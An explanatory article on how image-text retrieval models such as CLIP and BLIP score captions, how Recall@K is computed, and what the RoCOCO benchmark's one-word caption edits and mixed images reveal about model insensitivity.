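# How image-text retrieval models respond to one-word changes and altered images

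## How do image-text retrieval models work, and how is recall measured?

Image-text retrieval is the task of finding sentences that describe a given picture (image-to-text retrieval) or pictures that fit a given sentence (text-to-image retrieval). The given picture or sentence is the query, and the collection that the model ranks is the gallery. The model gives each gallery item a similarity score with the query and sorts the gallery by that score. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on models that combine vision and language, lists retrieval among the field's standard tasks, along with image captioning and answering questions about pictures.

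The best models do well on the usual tests, but a high score may not mean that a caption fits its image in every detail. *RoCOCO* (Park, Um and colleagues, 2023) added captions with one word changed, and images with another picture mixed in, to a standard gallery. For a photograph of a woman holding a red umbrella beside a tram, BLIP, a strong model, ranked the true caption below one that said she was holding a red gun. Interpreting such a result requires knowing how the model computes its scores and what recall, the standard measure, counts.

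### From pixels and words to a score

The simplest design is the dual encoder, and its best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, developed at OpenAI. One neural network, the image encoder, turns the picture into a list of numbers, a vector. A separate text encoder does the same for the caption. A final layer on each side brings both vectors to the same number of dimensions, and the model divides each vector by its own length, so that only its direction matters. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

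s(x, t) = (v · u) / (‖v‖ ‖u‖)

Here v is the vector of image x, u is the vector of text t, v · u is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If both vectors have length 1, the score is just v · u. *Benchmark Granularity and Model Robustness for Image-Text Retrieval* (Hendriksen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this score for both directions of search, swapping only the roles of query and gallery.

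The two encoders run separately, and the text encoder computes a caption's vector without access to the image, so the caption has the same vector whichever image it is compared with. This limits the model but also makes search fast, because a system can compute the vectors for the whole gallery in advance and then get all the scores by multiplying two matrices. For 5,000 images and 25,000 captions, it needs 30,000 encoder runs to score 125 million pairs.

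### What contrastive training rewards

The directions of the vectors have no meaning before training. Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained CLIP on them in batches of N pairs. Each batch has N × N possible pairings, of which N are real. Contrastive training adjusts both encoders so that the real pairs score high and the remaining N² − N score low. With N at 32,768, each batch has over a billion wrong pairings. For each image, CLIP multiplies its cosine scores with all N captions by a learned factor (capped at 100) and converts the results into probabilities that add up to one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the true caption's probability. Training repeats this calculation for each caption against all N images and averages the two losses.

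Contrastive training does not require a model to account for every word of a text. Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the exact words that accompany an image, but it learned slowly. They switched to what they saw as a potentially easier task, predicting which text "as a whole" belongs to which image. With the same simple text representation, replacing word prediction with the contrastive objective made learning about four times as efficient.

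Take a photograph of a boy flying a kite in a park, in a batch whose other captions concern pizzas, trains and weddings. The word "kite" is probably enough to single out the right caption. Suppose that the right caption scores 0.312 and each of the 32,767 others 0.09. With the factor at 100, the right caption then receives more than 99.99 percent of the probability. The loss is close to zero, whether or not the caption's vector holds any trace of "boy" or "park". Now add a near-copy in which the boy flies a trumpet, and let it score 0.314. The near-copy takes about 55 percent of the probability, the true caption drops to 45, and the loss is heavy. So the objective does punish confusion over a single word. Random batches just seldom contain the caption that would bring the confusion to light. (This follows from how the batches arise; it is not a measurement. In a batch of tens of thousands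 a second kite will sometimes turn up, and then the other words start to count.)

Dual encoders are older than CLIP. Earlier papers call them visual-semantic embedding models, and two such models, VSRN and VSE∞, recur in tests with edited captions. VSRN, introduced by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019) in *Visual Semantic Reasoning for Image-Text Matching*, uses an object detector to select 36 regions of the image, passes information between them, and feeds them one after another into a network whose final state is the image's vector. VSE∞, introduced by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020) in *Learning the Best Pooling Strategy for Visual Semantic Embedding*, omits most of these steps. Chen and colleagues found that a well-chosen pooling rule, such as taking the largest value across regions in each dimension, beat more elaborate ways of combining regions. VSE∞ learns its pooling rule from the data.

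Both models train on a triplet loss. For a matching image I and caption C it is

L = max(0, α − s(I, C) + s(I, Ĉ)) + max(0, α − s(I, C) + s(Î, C))

where Ĉ is the wrong caption in the batch that scores highest with I, and Î is the wrong image that scores highest with C. The loss reaches zero once the true pair beats its closest rival on each side by the margin α. Such a close rival is a hard negative. It puts more pressure on detail than a random caption does, but it is still a real caption of some other photograph and will usually differ from the true one in several words.

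### Matching image and text together

ALBEF and BLIP add a third network to the image and text encoders of a dual-encoder model. In *Align before Fuse*, Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) trained ALBEF's two encoders with a contrastive loss, as in CLIP, and placed the third network on top of them. This network processes the caption and image jointly through cross-attention, which lets the representation of each word draw on the relevant parts of the image, and outputs the probability that the two match. During training it learns to tell true pairs from false ones. The false pairs are sampled from the batch, and those with higher similarity scores from the two encoders are more likely to be chosen. Li, Li and colleagues (2022) kept this arrangement in *BLIP*. One BLIP model therefore gives two scores for the same pair, a cosine score from the two encoders and a matching score from the joint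 network. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) treats these as separate measures.

Running the joint network on all 125 million pairs would take far too long, so ALBEF and BLIP search in two steps. They use the cosine score to pick the k most promising candidates, then the matching score to rank them. On the MS-COCO test described below, BLIP uses k = 256, so for each image it reranks about one percent of the captions. *BLIP-2* (2023) and *ELIP* (2025) also rerank a shortlist. BLIP-2 reranks 128 candidates, and ELIP orders its candidates by the sum of both scores.

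The second step helps somewhat in ordinary search. On Flickr30K, a smaller collection with 1,000 test photographs, reranking 128 candidates raised ALBEF's average recall from 97.3 to 98.6 percent for finding texts and from 91.0 to 94.0 percent for finding images. The step matters more with near-copies, because a caption and its one-word variant usually have similar vectors. Both therefore tend to reach the shortlist, where the joint network's scores determine which comes first. Any weakness at that point is not due to separate encoding alone.

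It therefore helps to know whether a test used the second step, reranking. Park and colleagues' baseline recall figures, 81.9 percent for the base version of BLIP and 77.6 percent for ALBEF, agree with those the models' developers published for reranked search, which suggests that Park and colleagues used reranking too. They group CLIP with ALBEF and BLIP because all three were pretrained on very large collections, and they put VSRN and VSE∞ in a separate group. If the models were grouped by how they compute a score, CLIP would belong with VSRN and VSE∞.

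### MS-COCO 5K and Recall@K

Most of these tests use MS-COCO, a collection of 123,287 photographs with five captions each. The usual split assigns 113,287 images to training, 5,000 to validation and 5,000 to testing. The version called MS-COCO 5K uses all 5,000 test images and their 25,000 captions. In image-to-text retrieval, the model ranks all 25,000 captions for each query image, and in text-to-image retrieval it ranks all 5,000 images for each query caption.

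The usual measure is Recall@K, or R@K. Li and colleagues define it as the fraction of queries for which the correct item lies among the K closest:

R@K = (queries with a labelled match in the top K) / (all queries)

Papers report recall at K (R@K) for K = 1, 5 and 10. R@1 is the strictest, since it counts only matches ranked first. Each image has five labelled captions, and a model gets full credit for ranking any one of them in the top K, even if the other four rank far lower. Elsewhere in information retrieval, "recall" means the share of all relevant items that a search finds, which would be a harder standard here.

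Scores are much higher for image-to-text retrieval than for text-to-image retrieval. The base BLIP model reaches an R@1 of 81.9 percent from image to text and 64.3 percent from text to image, and the largest CLIP model that Park and colleagues tested reaches 56.0 and 36.1 percent. A random ranking would succeed once in 5,000 queries in either direction, so chance does not explain the gap. The gap probably arises because an image query succeeds if only the image's most distinctive caption ranks first, whereas text-to-image retrieval uses every caption as a query, including the vague ones.

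R@1 depends on the gallery being searched as well as on the model. Many older papers average over five sets of 1,000 test images instead of searching all 5,000. VSE++, an early dual encoder, has an image-to-text R@1 of 64.6 percent with the small galleries and 41.3 percent with the full one. When a model ranks by one fixed score, adding wrong items to the gallery can lower its R@1 but cannot raise it. R@1 also depends on the labels, because a caption written for another photograph counts as an error even if it fits the image.

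R@1 does not measure how close the captions' scores were. In the example below, which uses invented scores, the kite photograph is again the query, and a tester has added one edited caption to the gallery.

| Caption | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A boy flies a trumpet in a park | edited copy | 0.314 |
| A boy flies a kite in a park | labelled match | 0.312 |
| A child runs over the grass with a kite | labelled match | 0.305 |
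| A kite in the air above a small boy | labelled match | 0.298 |
| Two men repair a kite on a beach | caption of another image | 0.262 |
| Two pizzas on a wooden table | caption of another image | 0.087 |

The photograph's other two captions score below 0.26 and don't affect the result. Without the edited copy, a true caption ranks first and the query succeeds. With it, the query fails at K = 1 but still succeeds at K = 5. The edited copy scores only 0.002 higher than the true caption, less than a hundredth of the gap between the true caption and the pizza captions. If it had scored 0.310, the query would have counted as a success in R@1, even though the model would be no better at telling a kite from a trumpet. If it had scored 0.5, the query would still have counted as a single failure.

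### Three different faults

A result like this can reflect more than one fault, and the faults call for different tests.

Insensitivity means that the score changes too little when an edit changes the meaning. In the table, replacing a kite with a trumpet in the caption changed the score by 0.002. The evidence for insensitivity is the size of such changes relative to a comparable change, such as one produced by a harmless rewording. It doesn't matter which caption scores higher, so an edited caption scoring 0.310 would be equally good evidence.

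Preference for the edited item means that the model scores the wrong copy above the original. A single query in which the edited caption scores 0.002 higher is weak evidence of this, because a model that could not tell the two captions apart would still rank the edited one first about half the time. To establish a preference, a tester has to show over many queries that edited items score higher more often than chance would explain.

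A model is oversensitive when its score changes too much after an edit that keeps the meaning. For example, if a tester rewrites "A boy flies a kite in a park" as "A boy is flying a kite in a park" and the score drops from 0.312 to 0.240, below the score for the caption about two men on the beach, the model is oversensitive. Detecting this fault requires reworded captions that are still correct, because galleries full of wrong captions cannot reveal it.

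A model can have more than one of these faults at once. For example, its scores may barely change when a noun is replaced but change sharply when a caption is rephrased. Saying that a model "overweights an edit" can therefore mislead, because it could mean that the edited item scores too high (a preference) or that the edit changes the score too much (oversensitivity). Evidence of a preference must come from wrong captions that outscore their originals more often than expected by chance, and evidence of oversensitivity from correct rewordings whose scores change when they should stay the same.

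## How is a retrieval model tested with changed words and mixed images?

RoCOCO, short for Robustness Benchmark of MS-COCO, opens with BLIP's mistake over the woman with the red umbrella, in which BLIP ranked a false caption first after just one word, "umbrella", was changed to "gun". A single case could be an accident, so Park and colleagues wrote rules for producing altered captions and mixed images automatically and applied them to all 25,000 captions and 5,000 images of MS-COCO 5K. They posted a first version in April 2023 and published the final version in 2024 in the workshop proceedings of the European Conference on Computer Vision.

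The practical concern behind the benchmark is tampering. On a platform where anyone can upload content, a malicious user could post a doctored copy of a picture, or a text with one detail changed, and a search engine might return it instead of the original. The 2023 version therefore calls the edited items "adversarial" and their insertion an attack. The attack changes only the gallery and leaves the model, its training and the queries as they were.

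### Which word to replace

Park and colleagues replace one noun in each caption. A program called spaCy labels the parts of speech, and among the nouns they look for the one that contributes least to the caption's vector. They measure the contribution by deleting the word and encoding the caption again. The result is the word's embedding influence (EI):

EI(w) = 1 − (f(C) · f(C∖w)) / (‖f(C)‖ ‖f(C∖w)‖)

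Here f is the model's text encoder, C is the full caption and C∖w is the caption without the word w. The fraction is the same cosine used to score an image against a text, but here it compares two texts, so the image isn't used. If deleting the word leaves the vector's direction unchanged, the cosine is 1 and the EI is 0. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the caption about the woman has a cosine of 0.98 with the version without "umbrella" and 0.90 with the version without "tram". "Umbrella" has an EI of 0.02 and "tram" an EI of 0.10, so the test replaces "umbrella".

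The choice rests on the hypothesis that if the vector hardly moves, the model will confuse the new caption with the old one, however much the meaning has changed. For a dual encoder, geometry supports this. When all vectors have length 1, deleting w moves the caption's vector by √(2 · EI), and the caption's score with any image cannot change by more than that distance. An EI of 0.0002 limits the change to 0.02. An EI of 0.02 limits it to 0.2, although the actual change will usually be smaller, because the vector seldom moves straight towards the image's vector or straight away from it. The score can rise or fall within this limit, so a low EI is a reason to expect the two captions to score similarly, but not to expect the false one to score higher.

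This argument has two gaps. It covers only deleting a word, but the test replaces the word, and nothing limits how far the new word moves the vector. It also covers only the text encoder, but in BLIP and ALBEF the joint network determines the final ranking.

The noun that matters least can differ between models, so Park and colleagues compare EI values from VSRN, CLIP, VSE∞ and BLIP. They change the noun that most of the models rank lowest, choosing at random if several candidates remain. In more than 70 percent of captions, at least two of the four models ranked the same word lowest, which Park and colleagues take as a sign of a common vulnerability. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because some matches would occur by chance. "A boy flies a kite in a park" has only three nouns, so at least two of the four models must rank the same one lowest. Even with ten words to choose from,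 four random choices would include a match about half the time.

RoCOCO does not measure how a model handles an average one-word change, because the procedure selects words to which models react weakly. Recall probably falls more than it would with random nouns, since deleting low-EI nouns lowered recall more than deleting nouns at random. RoCOCO is not a worst-case test either, because an attacker could try hundreds of replacement words and keep whichever scored best.

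The four voting models are also among the 14 that Park and colleagues test, which might put them at a disadvantage. Park and colleagues acknowledge this risk in the final version of their paper but report no significant difference between the four voters and the other ten models. This is only mildly reassuring, because seven of those ten are further versions of CLIP, BLIP and VSE∞. Only ALBEF and two older models, SAF and SGR, come from outside these families.

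### Four sources of new words

The noun to be removed is the same under every rule. The rules differ in where the new word comes from.

| Rule | Source of the new word | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same-concept | the same group of concepts | umbrella → rope |
| Diff-concept | another group of concepts | umbrella → pizza |
| Rand-voca | the vocabulary of BERT, a language model | man → war |
| Danger | words related to public security | umbrella → gun |

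The concept groups come mostly from GRIT, a benchmark for general-purpose vision models that sorts nouns into 24 groups such as food, people and places. Park and colleagues added seven groups for words that GRIT does not cover: materials, colours, directions, shapes, numbers, events and parts of vehicles. Same-concept edits can therefore change a caption's brown dog to a green one, its crowd of hundreds to five people, or the position of a book from the top of a desk to the bottom. Some of these words are not nouns in their sentences. According to the datasheet for the 2023 version, spaCy sometimes mistakes other words for nouns, and a review will take place before publication.

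That review may explain a discrepancy between the two versions. With Rand-voca captions in the gallery, the base BLIP model has an R@1 of 64.5 percent in the 2023 version and 48.4 percent in the final version, although its score on the ordinary test is 81.9 percent in both. Since the ordinary score is the same, either the captions or the scoring method must have changed. Anyone comparing a new model with published RoCOCO results needs to know which version those results come from.

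The rules also differ in how much a failure means. A Same-concept caption often reads naturally, and only the picture shows that it is false. Random replacement produces sentences such as "A war on bicycle riding next to a train", which Park and colleagues give as an example of the method's limits. They argue that such sentences still test whether a model understands both the words and the picture. But a reader can reject this one without seeing the photograph. Ranking it first is therefore a striking mistake, but a model may rank it low only because the English is odd.

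Another weakness of the Danger rule is that the photograph doesn't always contradict the changed caption. A woman with an umbrella clearly isn't holding a gun, but the rule also changes "man" to "criminal", and a photograph of a man on a bicycle can't show whether he is a criminal. If a model ranks the "criminal" caption first, the result may be offensive, as the datasheet notes, and a platform would have good reason to avoid it, but it is poor evidence that the model missed something visible.

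### Blending and pasting images

For the image side Park and colleagues borrowed two techniques, Mixup and CutMix, that developers normally use to vary the training data of image classifiers. Each original test image xᵒ gets a partner xᶠ, an unrelated image from the same test set, chosen at random. The first kind of edit, Mix, blends the two:

x̃ = λxᵒ + (1 − λ)xᶠ

The mixing ratio λ is the original image's share of each pixel in the mixed image. If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the original and 50 in the partner image, its mixed brightness is 185 with λ = 0.9 and 170 with λ = 0.8. The result looks like a double exposure in which the partner image is faint, though somewhat stronger at λ = 0.8.

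The second kind of edit, Patch, leaves most pixels alone and replaces the rest completely:

x̃ = M ⊙ xᵒ + (1 − M) ⊙ xᶠ

M is a mask of the same width W and height H as the image. It holds a 1 wherever the original stays and a 0 inside a patch at a random location, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Here λ is the share of the area that survives:

λ = (sum of all entries of M) / (W × H)

At 0.9, the patch covers a tenth of the picture, and at 0.8, a fifth. If the patch had the same proportions as the picture, its width and height would be about 32 percent of the picture's at 0.9 and 45 percent at 0.8. By the formula, the patch is cut from the same location in the partner image and is not a reduced copy of the whole image.

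A lower λ always means a heavier edit. The main tests use 0.9 and 0.8, and further tests go down to 0.6. Park and colleagues generate the mixed images three times with different random choices and average the results. Averaging matters most for Patch, because one patch may cover empty sky and the next a face.

Mixed images are a less clear-cut test than altered captions. Replacing "umbrella" with "gun" makes a caption false, but "a giraffe eats from a tree" still fits a photograph of a giraffe after an aeroplane is blended in at 10% opacity. Even a patch pasted onto the image makes the caption false only if it hides something the caption mentions. Park and colleagues argue that people would prefer the clean picture. They are surely right, but that preference concerns the quality of the picture more than the truth of the caption, and training a model only to match content to words does little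 to teach it that preference.

Faint double exposures and rectangular patches from other pictures are also rare in ordinary photo collections. The final version acknowledges that the altered images are unnatural and may differ from the kind of data the models were trained on. A high score for such an image may therefore reflect erratic behaviour on unfamiliar input as well as insensitivity to detail. This objection applies less to the tampering scenario, because an attacker can upload any image.

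### The doubled galleries and two new measures

Each of the four word rules produces 25,000 altered captions, one for every original. Park and colleagues add one set at a time, so each image query searches 50,000 captions, including its five labelled matches and five altered copies of them. For caption queries, they add one mixed copy of each image, so each query searches 10,000 images. The labels do not change, and every added item counts as wrong.

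An image query counts as correct in R@1 if any of the image's five true captions ranks first, so a model can fail to separate the other four from their altered copies without lowering its score. A caption query has only one correct image, which must rank first.

Two measures accompany R@1. The drop rate expresses the fall as a share of the original result:

drop rate = (R@1 − R@1 with edited items) / R@1

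The Recall Score of Manipulated Samples, or RSMS, is the share of queries for which an edited item comes first:

RSMS = (queries with an edited item at rank 1) / (all queries)

The 2023 version calls this second measure Incorrect Recall@1. This name is less clear, because an ordinary caption of the wrong photograph is also an incorrect result but does not count towards the measure.

Suppose a hypothetical model answers 4,000 of 5,000 image queries correctly, for an R@1 of 80 percent. After the altered captions are added to the gallery, the model ranks a true caption first for 3,000 queries, an altered one for 1,300 and an unedited caption of another photograph for 700. R@1 is now 60 percent, the drop rate is 25 percent and RSMS is 26 percent. The model had previously answered 1,000 of the 1,300 queries correctly. In the other 300, an altered caption only replaced another wrong answer.

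For a model that ranks everything by one fixed score, RSMS cannot be smaller than the fall in percentage points (20 in the example), because only a new item can push a true caption out of first place. It can be much larger if the model already made many errors before the new items were added. The drop rate also tends to make a weak model look worse. A loss of ten points is a drop rate of 20 percent for a model that starts at 50, but only 12.5 percent for one that starts at 80. Both figures are therefore best read alongside the original R@1. Like R@1, neither measures the margin by which an edited item won.

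### Visible edits and invisible noise

The word "adversarial" usually refers to something else in research on image models. In the standard attack, someone with access to the model computes a small change δ to an image x that shifts the model's output as far as possible. For a retrieval model with a caption t, the attacker would solve

maximise |s(x + δ, t) − s(x, t)|, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

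where ε is so small that a viewer notices nothing. The picture keeps its meaning, and a sound model's score should hardly move. Attacks on text often follow the same principle by swapping a few characters, substituting a synonym or paraphrasing the sentence.

Unlike invisible noise, the edits by Park and colleagues are easy to see, and their text edits are meant to change what the caption says. They choose the new words and partner images at random within each rule, without searching for the combination that does the most damage to a particular model's score. Invisible noise should not change the score, but replacing "umbrella" with "gun" in a caption should lower it. A model that ignored every small change would be unaffected by the noise but would do badly on RoCOCO, so good results on one test don't imply good results on the other. Noise can reveal oversensitivity, while altered captions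 can reveal insensitivity or a preference for the edited item.

### Earlier tests with one wrong word

Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, made incorrect captions, called foils, by replacing one noun in an MS-COCO caption with another from the same broad category, such as "dog" for "bird". They replaced a word only if at least two captions of the image used it, and they excluded any new word that named an object labelled in the image. For each image, they kept the foil to which a captioning system gave the highest probability. Models from image captioning and question answering had to classify a caption as correct or wrong, find the wrong word and supply the right one. The best model classified 64 percent of the captions correctly, but recognised only 36 percent of the foils. The majority verdict of three people was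 correct for 93 percent of captions. A model given only the text scored 56 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the wording alone gave little indication of which captions were foils.

Shi, Mao and colleagues (2018) brought altered captions into retrieval in *Learning Visually-Grounded Semantics from Contrastive Adversarial Samples*, the closest forerunner of RoCOCO. They changed nouns, numbers and relations, so "A person feeding a cat with a banana" might become a sentence about a dog, about five cats, or about a cat feeding a person. They used WordNet, a database of relations between words, to rule out noun replacements that are broader or narrower terms for the original. For example, "animal" cannot replace "cat", because the caption would still be true.

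RoCOCO adds mixed images, uses EI to select words, and covers far more recent models, but its 2023 description lacks the safeguards of its predecessors. Under Same-concept, the new word only has to belong to the same group as the original, and two words from one group can both fit a picture. For example, a table may hold both round and square dishes. Some captions counted as wrong are therefore true, and a model loses credit for a defensible answer. Careful checks do not remove such cases entirely. Shekhar and colleagues found that all three of their judges had accepted a caption about "blue and banana large birds", in which the procedure had replaced "orange" with "banana" because it mistook the colour for the fruit.

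The tests also differ in how many altered captions they include for each query image. Shi and colleagues started with a gallery of 5,000 captions for 1,000 test images and added 300 altered captions for each query image, 60 for each of its true captions. With these added, the R@1 of VSE++ fell from 55.7 to 35.6 percent. RoCOCO includes only five altered captions for each query image, one for each true caption. Each additional altered caption gives the model another chance to rank a false caption above the true ones, so the size of the drop depends on the number of altered captions as well as on the model.

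## Why do edited captions and images rank so high?

When Park and colleagues added captions in which a random word had replaced one noun, the R@1 of BLIP's base version fell from 81.9 to 48.4 percent, and an altered caption ranked first for 44.1 percent of the images. They argue that edited items rank high because models rely on a few words or image regions and neglect the rest. If "woman" and "tram" largely determine how well a caption fits its photograph, replacing "umbrella" with "gun" will hardly change the score. Another possible explanation is that something in the edited item, such as the new word, raises its score. If edited items win because the change is too slight to register, a caption with several wrong words should be easier to reject than a caption with one. It should be harder to reject if the new words raise the score. RoCOCO includes three further experiments that help decide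 between these explanations.

### Deleting one noun

Replacing a word removes the old word and adds a new one. To isolate the effect of removing a word, Park and colleagues deleted a noun from each caption and added the shortened captions to the gallery. They deleted either the noun with the lowest EI (the one whose removal moves the caption's vector least), the noun with the highest EI, or a random noun. The table gives the drop rates for five of the eight models they tested. Fine-tuned BLIP, unlike zero-shot BLIP, had further training on MS-COCO.

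| Model | Lowest-EI noun deleted | Random noun deleted | Highest-EI noun deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP ViT-B, fine-tuned | 27.6% | 20.0% | 11.2% |
| BLIP ViT-B, zero-shot | 48.5% | 35.4% | 19.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 30.0% | 24.1% | 13.3% |
| VSE∞ (WSL grid) | 44.7% | 38.2% | 28.4% |
| VSRN | 26.8% | 15.1% | 17.5% |

(Park and colleagues print 22.5 percent for fine-tuned BLIP with a random noun deleted, but their recall figures give 20.0. They seem to have swapped the drop rate with the RSMS.)

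All eight models lost the most recall when the lowest-EI noun was missing. A model that could not distinguish a shortened caption from a complete one would choose between them at random and lose about half of its R@1. Zero-shot BLIP and the three versions of VSE∞ come close to that, losing 45 to 49 percent. These losses are the best evidence in RoCOCO for insensitivity, because the shortened captions contain no new word that could have attracted the models.

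The score seems to depend on several words, to very different degrees, and the experiment does not show that any single word dominates it. If one noun did, a caption without it would almost never outrank a complete one, and deleting the highest-EI noun would barely lower R@1. Yet deleting that noun reduced fine-tuned BLIP's R@1 by 11.2 percent and VSE∞'s by 28.4 percent. EI is also an imperfect guide to which words matter for the match, because deleting a word can move the caption's vector a long way without moving it away from the image's vector.

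Ranking a shortened caption first is also a milder error than ranking an altered one first. "A woman holding a red standing next to a tram" is ungrammatical, but nothing in the photograph contradicts it, whereas the caption with the red gun is false.

### Masking parts of an image

For images, Park and colleagues blacked out each of 16 parts of a picture in turn and measured the cosine between the vectors of the masked and intact pictures. They show results for two pictures whose mixed copies had ranked first. In one, the cosine stays above 0.999 when certain parts are blacked out (an influence of less than 0.001 on the scale used for EI) but falls to 0.94 for another part (an influence of 0.06). The pasted patches had covered a kite in one picture and a man's face in the other, but left more influential parts, a boy and a toilet, visible.

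The two pictures only illustrate the explanation, because Park and colleagues chose cases where the mixed image won. They give no averages and no comparison with cases where it lost. A proper test would paste patches over the least and the most influential parts of many images and compare the losses, as the deletion experiment did with nouns. Blacking out a sixteenth of a photograph also produces an unusual image, so the black rectangle itself, rather than the missing content, may cause part of the change in the vector.

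### Replacing two to five words

In the third experiment, Park and colleagues replaced two, three, four or five words of each caption with random words from BERT's vocabulary. They averaged the results over three random seeds. Because some captions are short, they allowed any word to be replaced, including "a" and "of".

| Model | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP ViT-B, fine-tuned | 10.1% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
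| BLIP ViT-B, zero-shot | 24.8% | 10.7% | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 15.5% | 10.4% | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| VSRN | 14.4% | 9.1% | 5.3% | 3.2% |
| VSE∞ (WSL grid) | 39.5% | 33.3% | 26.9% | 21.7% |

The drop rate shrank with every additional random word for all 14 models. This suggests that edited captions rank high mainly when they stay close to the original. If the random words themselves raised a caption's rank, five of them should have done more harm than two. Mixed images follow the same pattern, since heavier blending and larger patches generally do less harm than lighter blending and smaller patches.

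The one-word results are not directly comparable with the multi-word results because the two tests replace different kinds of words. The one-word test always replaces a noun with little influence on the vector, while the multi-word test can replace any word, including the most influential one. Fine-tuned BLIP loses 40.9 percent with one random word in each caption and 10.1 percent with two, a difference that reflects the choice of words as well as their number.

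VSE∞ improves much more slowly than the other models. When each added caption contains five random words, about half of a ten-word sentence, VSE∞ still ranks one of these captions first for 27.5 percent of the images. Park and colleagues note that models with large-scale pretraining do better when several words are replaced. Pretraining cannot be the whole reason, because VSRN had no large-scale pretraining and loses only 3.2 percent at five words, less than any of the three CLIP models.

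ALBEF's results need a different explanation. Its drop rate barely changes, from 6.6 percent at two words to 5.6 percent at five. At five words, R@1 is 4.3 percentage points lower, but an edited caption ranks first for only 0.32 percent of the images. Nearly all of the loss must therefore come from ordinary captions of other photographs, so it is not a sign that ALBEF confuses the edited captions with the originals. The added captions may push true ones off the shortlist before the joint network can score them, or the two tests may have used different settings.

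Park and colleagues also looked at the nonsensical captions that BLIP had ranked first, and found that many still contained a correct keyword, such as one for the motorcycle in the picture. They conclude that the model may rely on specific words rather than the whole sentence. The examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because when an edit keeps six of ten words, most of the edited captions will contain a correct keyword, including those that BLIP ranks low. The conclusion would be better supported if the captions ranked first had kept their keywords more often than those ranked lower, but Park and colleagues do not make that comparison.

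### What insensitivity leaves unexplained

For 12 of the 14 models, replacing a word with a random one does more harm than replacing it with one from the same concept group. Fine-tuned BLIP ViT-B loses 40.9 percent of its R@1 with Rand-voca captions and 27.6 percent with Same-concept captions. The three versions of VSE∞ also lose far more to random words, while the difference between the two rules is small for the CLIP models. The small size of the changes therefore can't fully explain the harm. If it did, same-concept words should do more harm than random ones, because "rope" is closer to "umbrella" than most words in BERT's vocabulary are.

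The deletion experiment helps to locate the extra loss. For fine-tuned BLIP ViT-B, deleting the lowest-EI noun costs 27.6 percent, exactly as much as replacing a noun with one from the same group. So the Same-concept word does no more damage than a gap would, while the random word adds some 13 points. Zero-shot BLIP ViT-B also loses slightly more to random words than to deletion. The other six models in the deletion experiment lose less to random words, as one would expect if the wrong word counted at least a little against the caption. (The comparison is rough, because Park and colleagues may not have deleted exactly the nouns that the altered captions replace.)

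For BLIP ViT-B, then, something about a random word or the odd sentence around it seems to raise the score. Park and colleagues suggest that models are vulnerable to combinations of words that rarely occur in their training captions. This identifies when the score is unreliable, but doesn't explain why the errors favour the false caption. The effect also has a limit. When several words are replaced with random ones from the same vocabulary, whatever the strange words add to the score doesn't make up for the loss of the ordinary ones.

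### The bag-of-words account

A bag of words is a text reduced to the words it contains, without their order, so "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" become the same text. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) argue that many models come close to processing captions this way. They built a benchmark called ARO (Attribution, Relation, and Order), with more than 50,000 test cases, and used it to test the models CLIP, BLIP, Flava and X-VLM.

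In ARO's relation test, a model is given a photograph cropped to two objects and chooses between a true caption and a copy of it with the two objects swapped. The test has 23,937 cases covering 48 relations, such as "behind" and "eating". The attribution test has 28,748 cases and swaps the objects' properties instead, so that "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door". A model that ignored word order would score about 50 percent on both tests.

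| Model | Attributes | Spatial relations | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 88% | 66% | 56% |
| CLIP | 62% | 56% | 61% |

X-VLM reaches 87 percent on attributes and Flava 73. On relations, Flava scores only 25 percent, so it ranks the wrong caption higher three times out of four. Ignoring word order can't explain this, because a model that ignored it would be right half the time. Flava's result is what this report earlier called a preference for the edited item. BLIP's 88 percent on attributes is also too high for a bag-of-words model. Part of that score may come from the language alone, since a reader can reject "the open cat" without looking at the picture.

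ARO also tests sensitivity to word order in general. A model must pick the original caption from five versions, four of which have their words rearranged by fixed rules, so guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time. One rule turns a remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair into a blue scene with a green ball and a remarkable chair. BLIP does well on attributes but scores much closer to chance on this test, and Flava scores below chance.

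To find out why ordinary retrieval tests had not revealed this, Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in all the captions of MS-COCO and Flickr30K. In a separate experiment, they cut each image into four rows, four columns or nine rectangles and shuffled the pieces. They ran each version three times, and most models lost little recall in any of them. A model can therefore do well on these tests without using word order or image layout, presumably because the captions of other photographs usually contain different words.

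Yuksekgonul and colleagues use this to explain the fault. Contrastive training optimizes a model for the same task that retrieval tests measure. If the task can be done without word order, training does little to make the model represent it, and the model can succeed by ignoring it. Similarly, in the earlier kite example, one distinctive noun was enough to bring the loss close to zero. The argument shows that models could do the task without word order, but not that they all do, and Hendriksen and colleagues found in their own tests that order does matter.

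Park and colleagues describe their multi-word results as consistent with the bag-of-words account. Strictly speaking, the account does not predict RoCOCO's one-word failures, because replacing "umbrella" with "gun" changes the contents of the bag. A deliberately crude model makes the difference clear. Suppose that a caption's score were the sum of what its words contribute:

s(x, t) = Σ a(w, x), summed over the words w in caption t

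Here a(w, x) is the contribution of word w for image x. Shuffling the words doesn't change the sum, while replacing w with w′ changes it by a(w′, x) − a(w, x). If "umbrella" contributes 0.01, "tram" 0.12 and "gun" nothing, then replacing "umbrella" with "gun" lowers the sum by 0.01, and replacing "tram" with "gun" lowers it by 0.12. Replacing five words removes all five contributions, which is why heavier edits are easier to reject.

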